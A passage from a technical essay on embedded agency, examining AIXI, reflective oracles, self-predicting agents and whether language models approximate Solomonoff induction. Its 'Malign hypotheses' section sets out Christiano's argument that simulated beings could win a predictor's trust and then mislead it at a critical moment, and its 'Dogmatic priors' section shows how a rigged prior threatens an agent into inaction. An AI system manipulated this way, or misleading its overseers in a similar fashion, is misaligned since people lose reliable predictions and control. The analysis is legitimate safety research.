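*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the interface assumption holds. It models the world as cells that all update by the same local rule, and the agent as a group of those cells. Some of the agent's cells store its internal state, and others are its inputs and outputs. If the input cells are exactly the cells that can influence the internal state over some fixed number of steps, the agent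 interacts with the rest of the world as a policy does with an environment. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. If the internal state is a 10-by-10 block, the 44 cells surrounding it can affect it in one step, so all 44 would have to be inputs. For a robot, the condition fails if anything, such as radiation or a technician's update, reaches its memory without passing through its sensors.

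### Heat, radiation and source code

In the Heating Up game, which Wyeth takes from Nate Soares, an agent may take one of ten prizes from a box. It could crack the box and take all ten, but this requires a lot of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI cannot handle this game because it does not model its calculations as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI would learn how its calculations affect the heat if it controlled which calculations its hardware ran. This reply does not apply to AIXItl, which runs every policy on its list in every cycle and so cannot limit its heat by computing less.

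Wyeth also considers a case that is harder for AIXI, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

In a companion to the Heating Up game, the Precommitment game, the agent's source code matters directly. The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of everything the robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will swap cargo with Rob, but it cannot simulate Rob's whole program to check that Rob will keep the bargain. It therefore reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and agrees only if they contain a simple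 program that is certain to drop the cargo. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Rewrite the eight registers so that they contain the required program.
3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A short program with these steps written into it scores $100. AIXItl can score at most the $1 it started with, no matter how high its limits are or how often it replays the game. It controls only the register that holds Rob's next command, and it cannot use that command to rewrite the registers Omega inspects. AIXI would also score at most $1, even in a world that could run it.

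Another program could issue the same commands as the winning one at every history but store its code differently. The two programs would have the same policy, but Omega would refuse to trade with the second. Omega does not meet the definition of an environment, because its response depends on more than the history and the agent's action.

AIXItl would win if it sat outside the game and designed Rob's program, as its defenders can point out, but the program running inside the game would then not be AIXItl. Any agent that a company builds will be inside the world. Defenders can also call the game unfair, since for any agent there is some game that punishes it. But Omega's rule does not single out AIXItl, because any program that can rewrite its own registers can satisfy it. Heating Up poses a similar problem even though nobody reads the code.

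Another reply is that AIXI considers worlds that contain a computable approximation of itself and that will soon start responding to that approximation's output. AIXI might then treat changes to the approximation as changes to itself. But it isn't guaranteed to find such a world likely or to work out how to make the right changes. A designer could instead connect AIXItl's output to its own code. The resulting agent would no longer be AIXItl, and AIXItl's optimality theorem would not cover the programs it might turn itself into.

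The game is a counterexample to the broader claim that, on a physical machine, AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the same limits. It is consistent with the theorem itself, which compares policies that act only through an output channel.

### Why AIXI lies outside its own hypotheses

A second difficulty would remain even with perfect isolation. AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. A world that contains another AIXI is therefore not, in general, among its hypotheses, and the theorems about learning the true environment do not apply there.

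In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so each benefits from predicting the other. If the players are programs and each runs the other to predict its move, neither calculation ends.

Adding the other agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this changes the first agent's mixture and may therefore change its best policy. The second agent then needs a new hypothesis too, and so on. The solution has to be a class of policies that contains the best responses to mixtures over that class. An agent has a *grain of truth* if its prior gives some weight to what the others will actually do.

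*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defects forever. The best response to a mixture of these strategies is also in the class. However, the class works only for a single game that the players already know.

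### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) constructs much larger classes by giving every program access to the same imaginary device. The device answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T may also consult the device. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

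The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the device answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case a random answer is permitted.

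An agent can use the device to choose its actions. To compare left with right, when values lie between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})\big)$$

and sets p to 1/2. It goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. In a tie the answer may be random, but both actions are then optimal. Exact ties, which help to make AIXI so hard to compute, therefore cause no trouble here. The best policy for a mixture of programs with access to the device is itself such a program, so the class contains its own optimal agents as well as every computable policy.

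*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable. In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian agents that share an oracle and care mainly about the next round come to choose almost at random, which is close to the game's Nash equilibrium. There are also limit-computable agents whose probability of playing within ε of the best response tends to 1, even if they know neither the rules nor that other players exist. These agents use *Thompson sampling*. They repeatedly draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and, for a while, follow the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true.

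A drawback of these results is that when a program stalls, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in a consistent but otherwise arbitrary way. In the earlier example where 2/7 of the probability was missing, an oracle could raise the probability of a 1 from 1/7 to as much as 3/7. If a 1 stands for an accident, this could triple the estimated risk without any basis in the data.

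All the agents must also use the same oracle, and many oracles exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* finds this assumption hard to justify for agents in general, though it may be reasonable for parts of one system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that agents based on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, and so already know every consequence of their beliefs.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

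A simpler approach would keep Solomonoff's prior but apply it to the whole record of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these predictions *joint AIXI*. But the agent's own actions may follow no pattern that the prior can learn, and this can spoil its predictions of percepts that do follow one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assume that an adversary chooses them.

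Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which each percept copies the action before it. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint prior's probability for the correct percept keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1, even though a person would soon see the pattern.

AIXI's usual mixture, which takes the actions as given and predicts only percepts, cannot fail in this way. If the copying environment has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the mixture's total log loss is at most 10 bits, whatever the actions are. On the adversary's sequence, the joint prior's total log loss on the percepts grows without limit. Proofs that rely on the true environment's fixed weight, such as Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the number of safety handovers, therefore do not automatically carry over to joint AIXI.

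Rescaling the joint prior's predictions so that they sum to one partly fixes the problem. The predictions then converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments but leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, so their result shows only that a guarantee is missing.

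### Agents that learn from their own choices

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, but they have a grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it would take that action, so it treats its own choices as evidence about the rest of the world.

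This affects how the agent treats copies of itself. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent is 90% sure that the copy will make the same choice it does, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If the agent instead treats the copy's choice as an independent coin flip, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

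A universal prior encourages the first way of reasoning. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The paper proves that under any such prior, some policies and environments are related to an arbitrarily high degree.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces an alternative to reflective oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a whole mixture of universes, which may contain agents that consult the oracle.

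| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Any single program | The universal mixture |
| Probability lost when programs stall | Reassigned arbitrarily | Left out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can be exact over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps that can grow |

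Learning from one's own actions can also preserve mistakes. If an agent believes that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it never departs and so never discovers its error. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response. A useful specification therefore has to fix the prior, because requiring only "the best response to some beliefs about oneself and the world" permits every deterministic policy, including dangerous ones.

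Wyeth proposes a related agent, self-reflective AIXI, which could cope with the radioactive rooms. It uses a reflective oracle to predict the whole record and chooses only its next action, without assuming that it will control later ones. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves after entering certain rooms.

The same caution can hold it back, as it held back Self-AIXI in the earlier button example. In a version that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, a good swimmer never swims to a better island because it fears it would choose to drown once in the water. An agent that trusted its plan would make the swim, but it would also keep returning to the radioactive rooms. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes self-reflective AIXI nearly optimal, but he now marks the theorem as broken.

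### Embedded ideals as targets for refinement

Reflective and self-predicting agents are better ideals than AIXI for a world that contains other agents like them, but they are not easier to implement exactly. The hypotheses of reflective AIXI include every computable environment, so the earlier proof that no program refines AIXI also shows that no deterministic program refines reflective AIXI.

Approximation is no easier to certify, because limit computability gives no bound on a program's current error. The theorems about mutual prediction would also apply to two companies' products only if both companies approximated the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. It leaves open how much of the benefit would remain and how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals.

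The theorems about these agents mostly concern prediction and how well agents respond to one another. Guaranteeing that an agent never causes a certain event would require a new proof. The theorems also set no limits on response time, memory use or heat, because the agents have unlimited computing power.

For a single controller on well-isolated hardware, it is more practical to keep an ordinary guarantee as the specification and prove separately that the machine conforms to the interface. The second proof would have to show that the program responds before each deadline, stays within its memory and changes only when an authorised person updates it. Where many copies of an agent interact, the specification has to cover the whole group, because the copies affect one another through their percepts even if each machine is isolated.

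## Whether the ideal is worth refining

A company can prove an ordinary guarantee for its own controller without mentioning AIXI. The ideal is worth the extra work only if it helps people find such guarantees, or if programs behave better as they approximate it more closely.

### Starting with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls one defence of ideal agents *unbounded analysis*. Researchers first ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and then how to solve it with less. The usual example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained that a computer with enough time could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards.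 No computer could finish that search, but researchers now knew what a chess machine should calculate, which Poe had not, and the remaining difficulty was speed.

On this view, researchers who cannot describe a safe agent even with unlimited computation are missing an idea that faster computers will not supply. Exact definitions also make mistakes easier to find. Because Hutter had defined AIXI and its hypotheses precisely, critics could prove that AIXI is not one of those hypotheses.

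*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors all work or worked at Google DeepMind, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly yield a recipe for building a modern engine. The paper adds that a fair comparison is between AIXI and a learning algorithm given the same data. A specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually outperforms it as the tests broaden. The paper also concedes that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that critics may reject average performance over all computable worlds as a measure of usefulness in ours.

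The central premise is that if we don't know how to solve a problem with unlimited computation, we don't know how to solve it with less. This holds as long as nothing else changes, because a program that solves a problem on a small computer also runs on a large one. But in matching pennies, giving both players unlimited computation creates an endless regress that two simple programs can avoid. A solution that uses unlimited computation also doesn't always lead to a practical one. AIXItl, for example, is computable, but its search would take too long to finish on any real machine.

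### Dogmatic priors

A faithful implementation of AIXI would also reproduce its faults. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. They call the resulting prior *dogmatic*.

For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any universal mixture ξ, we can define a new environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. We can then mix this environment with ξ in the ratio 100 to 1. The result still gives some weight to every environment in ξ, so it is also a universal mixture.

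While the agent does nothing, the two parts make identical predictions, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because only ξ allows any reward afterwards. If doing nothing is worth 0.02, the agent does nothing, even if moving would earn 1 forever. Because it never tests the threat, it can't discover that the threat is false.

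This does not contradict the proof that no program refines AIXI. That proof uses an environment in which the program receives no reward, and the dogmatic argument fails once the value of following π falls below about 0.01. As long as the value stays above that level, a program that does nothing takes AIXI's unique best action at every history it reaches, so its developer could truthfully say that it has matched AIXI in every situation so far.

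Defenders can reply that nobody would choose a universal machine that gives the threatening environment a large weight, and that a more natural machine would give it a tiny one. This is plausible, but the optimality theorems hold equally for every universal machine, so a preference for natural ones needs a separate justification. A designer can also make the agent explore. In Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, mentors sometimes act, and if a mentor moves without being punished, that shows that the threat is false.

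### Malign hypotheses

A natural machine might still give high weight to dangerous hypotheses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in 2016 in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, and others have since summarized his argument as the claim that the universal prior is *malign*.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them.
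2. Those beings could work out that agents elsewhere make decisions with a universal prior, and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses.
3. They could arrange for the part of their universe that serves as the program's output to match the data such an agent sees.
4. Having predicted correctly for a long time, they could change their predictions at an important moment to influence the agent's decision.

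The beings matter only if their hypothesis has enough weight compared with an honest one. An honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and the location of the agent's sensor. Suppose the laws take 300 bits and the location takes 200, for a total of 500. The beings' universe might take 250 bits and the location of its output another 50. If the beings devote $2^{-150}$ of their efforts to this sensor, that adds 150 bits, for an effective length of 450, and their hypothesis has $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument depends on the beings finding important sensors by reasoning, which adds nothing to the program's length.

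One reply is that deceivers lose weight in the mixture when they make false predictions. Suppose the data are deterministic and the true hypothesis has one thousandth of the current weight. The mixture's total future log loss is then at most log₂ 1000, or just under 10 bits. Each time deceivers push the probability of the true next symbol below 1/2, the mixture loses more than 1 bit, so this can happen at most nine times. Nine such errors may be tolerable in a weather forecast, but a single one could be enough to make an agent open a reactor valve. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator offers a better defence, provided that the truth is among its leading models.

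Another reply is that the beings have no reason to influence agents that cannot exist. No one can run exact Solomonoff induction, and a practical approximation may never consider a simulated universe. Limits on computing time therefore weaken the argument as Christiano framed it. If a program takes $10^{120}$ steps to simulate a universe, the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ divides the program's weight by that number, which is equivalent to making it about 399 bits longer.

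The same limits also remove some protection. An accurate simulation of our universe would be just as slow, so a time-limited mixture may not contain the true environment, in which case the bound of nine false predictions would no longer apply. The remaining hypotheses would be faster and less exact, and some might be programs that reason about what to predict. It is an open question whether such a program could be both hostile and short enough to matter.

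Ebtekar and Cohen's avoidance theorem is unusual because it holds despite both problems. Its proof works for any universal machine and does not require the true environment to have a large weight, so neither dogmatic nor malign hypotheses can make their ideal agent the first to trigger an event the theorem covers. These hypotheses could still make the agent less useful, since reducing the true environment's weight from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-500}$ makes the bound on safety handovers five times as large.

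### Is closer to the ideal better?

Even if the ideal had none of these faults, it might be a mistake to move a program towards it one step at a time. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimal outcome, meeting the remaining conditions is, in general, no longer desirable. For example, breaking up a polluting monopoly brings a market closer to perfect competition, but it may increase pollution, because competing firms produce more.

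An accurate model and a long planning horizon can interact in the same way. Suppose a robot scores 50 with a poor model and short plans, 20 with a poor model and long plans, and 100 with a good model and long plans. Lengthening the plans before improving the model makes the robot more like the ideal but lowers its score by 30 points. The planners that Tian, Wen and Li tested behaved like this, since more search eventually lowered their success rate.

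The theorem matters when the conditions affect one another. It does not show that moving closer to the ideal usually makes a program worse. Improving a robot's battery monitor, for example, is unlikely to make the robot's plans more dangerous. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier bound for programs that act almost exactly like the ideal in every situation, because second-best problems arise for programs that are still far from the ideal.

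In *Unsettled Thoughts*, a 2019 book on degrees of rationality, the philosopher Julia Staffel describes an ideal reasoner whose credences (degrees of belief) obey the laws of probability. She argues that people who cannot achieve this still benefit from coming closer, if they do so in the right way.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. They would pay 1.20 in total for a bet on each, but the two bets together always return 1, so they would be certain to lose 0.20. Changing both credences to 0.55 halves that loss and lowers their total squared error from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not it rains. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.15 would cut the certain loss to 0.05, but the squared error would rise to about 1.53 if it did not rain. Moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences guarantees greater accuracy, but merely reducing the distance from coherence does not.

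The nearest coherent credences in this example are 0.5 and 0.5, which is easy to calculate. Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable in general, so a developer cannot tell whether a change to a program moves it straight towards them. Coherence is also a much weaker ideal than safety, since an agent with a dogmatic prior is perfectly coherent.

Solomonoff hoped that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Sterkenburg asks what someone designing a learning system can learn from this standard. The ideal's one distinctive merit is that it learns every computable source, and no computable approximation does this. The theory also doesn't specify which approximations are better in the short term. He argues that the designer is left with little more than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

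### Networks trained on random programs

If trained neural networks already approximated Solomonoff induction, the theory would be more than a distant standard. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to produce such networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict outputs of up to 256 symbols. A network that minimised its loss on unlimited data of this kind would match a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior, but they call the assumptions this requires about the network and its training unrealistic.

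Most random programs print nothing interesting. Sampling them from a better distribution raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Under mild conditions, such a distribution provably still gives a universal prior, because using it is equivalent to choosing another universal machine. The network therefore approximates a different ideal.

They also trained networks on data from random context trees, the kind of hypothesis that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. For such data, a program can calculate the ideal Bayesian predictions exactly. The largest Transformer (the design behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design) matched the ideal on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although the exact method works at any length.

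For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact ideal to compare the networks with, so they calculated an upper limit on the ideal's loss from a shortened version of the program that had produced each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger networks did better. But the researchers call the limit "rather loose", so beating it does not show that a network is close to the ideal. If the ideal lost 20 bits and the limit were 60, a network that lost 50 would beat the limit and still be 30 bits worse than the ideal. Training on random programs also slightly improved the Transformers' accuracy on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks. The researchers state that they "cannot guarantee" that their networks are universal.

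*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related work. In one experiment, the source's statistics changed at unknown times. Over 256 symbols, the networks' total loss differed from that of an exact Bayesian method by roughly 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. The match is impressive on average, but it guarantees nothing about a source with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$. For such a source, Li and Teng's term η/w would be about 15,000, which is uninformative because the squared error over 256 predictions cannot exceed 512.

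Genewein and colleagues also split a network's expected loss on a source into three parts: the source's own randomness, the extra loss of Solomonoff's prior, and the gap between that prior and the network. They write the gap as a KL divergence averaged over data from the prior, but Li and Teng's results imply that the gap can be much larger than this average for a rare source.

### Language models

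Some researchers argue that language models, though they learn from human text, also approximate Solomonoff induction. *From AGI to ASI* describes their training as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression. A predictor that gives the next symbol a high probability can encode it in few bits, so better prediction allows better compression. A study by Delétang and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues review, tested how well models compressed one gigabyte each of images and speech. The percentages are compressed sizes relative to the original, so lower is better.

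| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, an image format | 61.7% | 37.6% | 61.7% |
| FLAC, an audio format | 60.9% | 30.3% | 60.9% |
| Small text-trained Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8% | 228.2% | 216.5% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,048% |

Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed images and sound better than formats designed for them, so it had evidently learnt patterns that are useful well beyond text. But Solomonoff's prior gives longer programs less weight, and Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 times as much space as the data. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) reports that much smaller networks can beat standard compressors even when their size is counted. According to Genewein and colleagues, the networks do this only on kinds of data they saw in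 training.

Other tests found departures from Bayesian prediction. If a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.6 on each of the next two flips of a coin, it may change its forecast for the second flip after seeing the first. But its possible new forecasts, averaged over how the first flip might land, must still come to 0.6. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues call language models among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far, but say the gap is "still large today".

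Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain that the argument turns a language model into a set of programs whose combined weight is a lower bound on the prior. Better training raises this bound, but a lower bound can give very different predictions from the quantity it bounds. On the toy machine with programs A, B and C, counting only program C gives 0101 a weight of 1/16, below the correct 5/16. Program C alone predicts that the next symbol is certainly 1, whereas the full prior gives 0 a probability of 4/5. Zenil and colleagues note that Wan and Mei explicitly assume in a later version that the lower bound is already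 close to the prior.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on streams of digits from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

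A model that falls more than 3.32 bits behind could still resemble a Bayesian mixture that gives the code a smaller weight. Over 256 digits, three models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit weights between about 1/128 and 1/8,000. Others kept falling further behind, which no mixture containing the code could do indefinitely. The test covers one artificial type of data and no model larger than 35 billion parameters, so it does not show how the strongest current models would do.

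### A preference for simplicity and a bound on error

Much of the case for networks as approximations is that they favour simple patterns, as Solomonoff's prior does. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who chose the parameters of small networks at random and found that the networks computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. They measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method based on finding repeated pieces.

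Two predictors can both prefer simplicity and still make very different predictions. A short program can print the digits of π, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict them. The digits contain no obvious repetition, so a predictor that favours strings with short Lempel–Ziv codes would keep giving each digit a probability of about 1/10. After a million digits, its total log loss would be about 3.3 million bits, while Solomonoff induction's would be no more than roughly the length of the program.

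Sterkenburg objects that every predictor favours strings that are short in some code, so a bias towards simplicity means little until someone specifies the code. He also argues that Solomonoff induction's reliability does not depend on this bias. The proof that it learns every computable source requires only that each source has some positive weight. Giving more weight to shorter programs affects how quickly it learns each source.

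Designers could try to build a preference for short descriptions into training. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) constructs a training objective with this preference. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases, but standard training methods failed to find that solution from a random start.

None of these results bounds the error of a deployed model. Suwandi points out that comparisons between language models and Solomonoff induction do not certify the error η that his theorems require, and neither does a low training loss. A developer can estimate η for context trees because the exact Bayesian predictions are available. Nobody has written down the mixture of sources that produced web text, so the same estimate is not possible for a model trained on it. The model's loss is the sum of the text's unpredictability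 and the model's excess error. If the loss is 0.8 bits per character, the excess could be 0.01 bits or 0.3 bits, and a developer cannot tell which from the loss alone.
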